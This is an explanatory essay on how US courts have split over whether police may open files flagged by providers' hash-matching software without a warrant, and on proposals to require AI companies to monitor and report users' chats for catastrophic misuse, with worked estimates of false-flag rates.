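In *United States v. Wilson*, Judge Berzon (2021) in effect treated email attachments like the films in *Walter v. United States*, which government agents needed a warrant to screen. In June 2015, Google's software found that four images attached to Luke Wilson's emails matched images that Google employees had earlier viewed and classified as abuse of young children. The software sent a report automatically. Nobody at Google or NCMEC opened the attachments, but an officer in San Diego did, without a warrant. The officer described the images in applications for warrants to search Wilson's email account and home. Police found thousands more images, and a court sentenced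 Wilson to 11 years in prison.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, vacated the conviction. Judge Berzon reasoned that Google's report gave only a general category, and that the officer learned what the images showed by looking at them. The police used this new information to get their warrants. The officer also intruded on Wilson's privacy more than Google had, because no person had opened these attachments before. Google's employees had seen supposedly identical images, but prosecutors had not proved that they were exact duplicates. Even if they were, Berzon held, looking at someone else's copy does not reduce Wilson's privacy in his own.

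A California appeals court had already reached the opposite conclusion about the same officer opening the same four images. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), another federal appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, also sided with the police in a case about Google's hash matching. It reasoned that a reliable match makes it virtually certain that a company employee has already seen the same image, so an officer who opens the file learns almost nothing new. The defendant had not challenged the trial court's finding that the matching was highly reliable.

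Courts continued to disagree in 2026. In *State v. Gasper*, Snapchat's software flagged a 16-second video, and according to the State Bar of Wisconsin, nobody at Snapchat or NCMEC viewed it. The Wisconsin Supreme Court nevertheless ruled in January that the private search doctrine applied. Courthouse News reports that Justice Rebecca Dallet agreed that the evidence could be used but rejected that reasoning, because Snapchat could not know from a hash match exactly what happened in the video. According to Bloomberg Law's *US Law Week March 2026 Circuit Split Review* (2026), the Fourth Circuit ruled the other way in March, holding that police in Virginia had violated the Fourth Amendment.

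| Court and case | Could police open the unviewed file without a warrant? |
|---|---|
| California Court of Appeal, *People v. Wilson*, 2020 | Yes |
| Sixth Circuit, *United States v. Miller*, 2020 | Yes |
| Ninth Circuit, *United States v. Wilson*, 2021 | No |
| Wisconsin Supreme Court, *State v. Gasper*, 2026 | Yes |
| Fourth Circuit, *United States v. Lowers*, 2026 | No |

Gasper has asked the US Supreme Court to take up the question. Wisconsin argued in June that the Court should decline, calling the case a "poor vehicle" for settling the split, according to Mealey's *Wisconsin Opposes High Court Review In Snapchat CyberTip Search Dispute* (2026).

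### What a human look is worth

Where courts follow Berzon, a company can make it unnecessary for police to get a warrant to open a file by having an employee open it first. Wisconsin Law Journal's *Fourth Amendment-Private Search Doctrine* (2026) describes a case in which a Google employee opened images from a user's photo account before reporting them. An officer who opens only those files sees nothing the employee had not already seen. OpenAI therefore has another practical reason to have a person review suspected abuse images, even those from customers with zero data retention.

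The employee also protects innocent users. If the software flags a harmless family photograph, the employee can dismiss it before the police hear about it. The drawbacks are that a stranger sees the photograph and that the company has to employ people to look at the images most harmful to reviewers.

Requiring a warrant also adds a human check, because a judge who works for neither the company nor the police must approve the search before an officer opens the file. By the time Wilson's case reached court, the San Diego task force had begun getting warrants whenever the provider had not viewed the images. Getting a warrant takes longer, but it gives users independent protection without requiring company employees to open private files. A supporter of automated monitoring could therefore welcome *Wilson*, because software can still find the files.

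These rulings concern copies of known images and may not apply to chats. A hash match is arguably virtually certain because someone has already seen the original. But no one has reviewed a new conversation before a classifier flags it, and at the invented service only 45% of flags were correct even after two good automated stages. If software alone referred such a conversation to the police, even a court that agreed with *Miller* might require a warrant before an officer read it, unless there was an emergency. If OpenAI's reviewers had read it first, the police would have a much better argument for reading the same text without a warrant.

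### How accurate are automated reports?

The courts have had to decide these cases with little information about how well the software works. In *Wilson*, the main evidence about Google's system was a two-page statement from a manager. It left out the instructions that Google gave the employees who classified the original images, and it didn't explain how Google computed its hashes. Those instructions matter because one wrong classification in the database could cause false reports about every user who has a copy of the image.

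FindLaw records that the trial judge in *Gasper* excluded the video partly because MD5, an older hashing method, is "not secure". Experts can deliberately create two different files with the same MD5 hash, but an accidental match is extremely unlikely. The objection may not have applied, since Wisconsin State Public Defender's *In eagerly-awaited decision, SCOW holds that police did not exceed scope* (2026) identifies Snapchat's program as PhotoDNA. PhotoDNA is designed to recognise altered copies as well as exact ones. This makes it more useful, but a match does not prove that two files are identical, which was one of Berzon's concerns.

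Neither case produced an error rate, and criminal cases are a poor source for one. If police open a flagged file and find a holiday photograph, they have nothing to prosecute, so the mistake never reaches a court. The totals that companies such as OpenAI publish don't help either, because they measure volume. NCMEC or the police could better estimate the error rate by recording whether the file was illegal in every report that no employee had checked. They should count hash matches separately from images that an AI classifier flagged as new abuse material, since the classifier has no known original to compare them with and will probably be wrong more often.

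### Treating AI companies like banks

For most other dangers, US law lets AI companies alert the police but doesn't clearly oblige them to. De Mello Barreto notes that a company may disclose a user's communications if it reasonably believes there is an immediate danger of death or serious injury. Lawmakers could create a duty by copying the rule on abuse material, so that a company had to report any serious misuse it found. But if a company had to report only what it found, it would have a reason not to look for misuse. It could move its models onto users' devices, or adopt encryption that keeps it from reading prompts.

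De Mello Barreto therefore considers a second model, the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which requires banks to keep records of customers' identities and transactions and to report transactions above certain amounts. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 1974, noting that the government needed legal process to get direct access to the records, and that the requirements covered specific kinds of transactions and were clearly connected to fighting crime. An AI version would require providers to keep records of a few very dangerous patterns, such as attempts to build biological weapons or hack critical infrastructure.

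Banks have an easier job, though, because any clerk or program can tell whether a deposit exceeds a set amount. No similar test separates a biology student's questions from a terrorist's, and the reporting thresholds that British Columbia wants would have the same problem.

The greater privacy of chats could also matter in court. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court gave phone location data more protection than bank records traditionally have, partly because it reveals so much about a person's life. De Mello Barreto argues that courts could apply the same reasoning to conversations with AI and find blanket monitoring unconstitutional. The safeguards in the proposal reflect this:

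- Providers would not send the government conversations in bulk that their software had not flagged.
- They would delete the records after a set time unless a warrant preserved them.
- The police could not use the records for anything except preventing catastrophic harm, even if they came across another crime.
- Independent boards would check that the monitoring did not expand, and users could sue over improper access.

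The ban on other uses would be the hardest to keep. Politicians would struggle to explain why the police had to ignore evidence of a murder that they found while looking for a bioweapon. But without the ban, a system built for a few catastrophic risks would soon become a general search of private conversations.

A duty to scan would also weaken the legal defence of the current reporting law. Courts have upheld that law because companies remain free not to search. The Ninth Circuit wrote in *United States v. Rosenow* that "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching". If the government ordered AI companies to scan every prompt, a court might treat the scan itself as a government search.

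De Mello Barreto's sketch has software do the scanning but doesn't specify whether a person would check a flag before the government received it. Suppose one exchange in 10 million at the invented service, or one a day, is an attempt at catastrophic misuse. Two automated stages as good as those described earlier would flag about 1,000 harmless exchanges a day, so only about 1 flag in 1,200 would be correct. If the provider reported every flag automatically, the government would receive about 365,000 harmless exchanges a year from this one service. A human reviewer could remove most of these, but might well miss the one real case a day.
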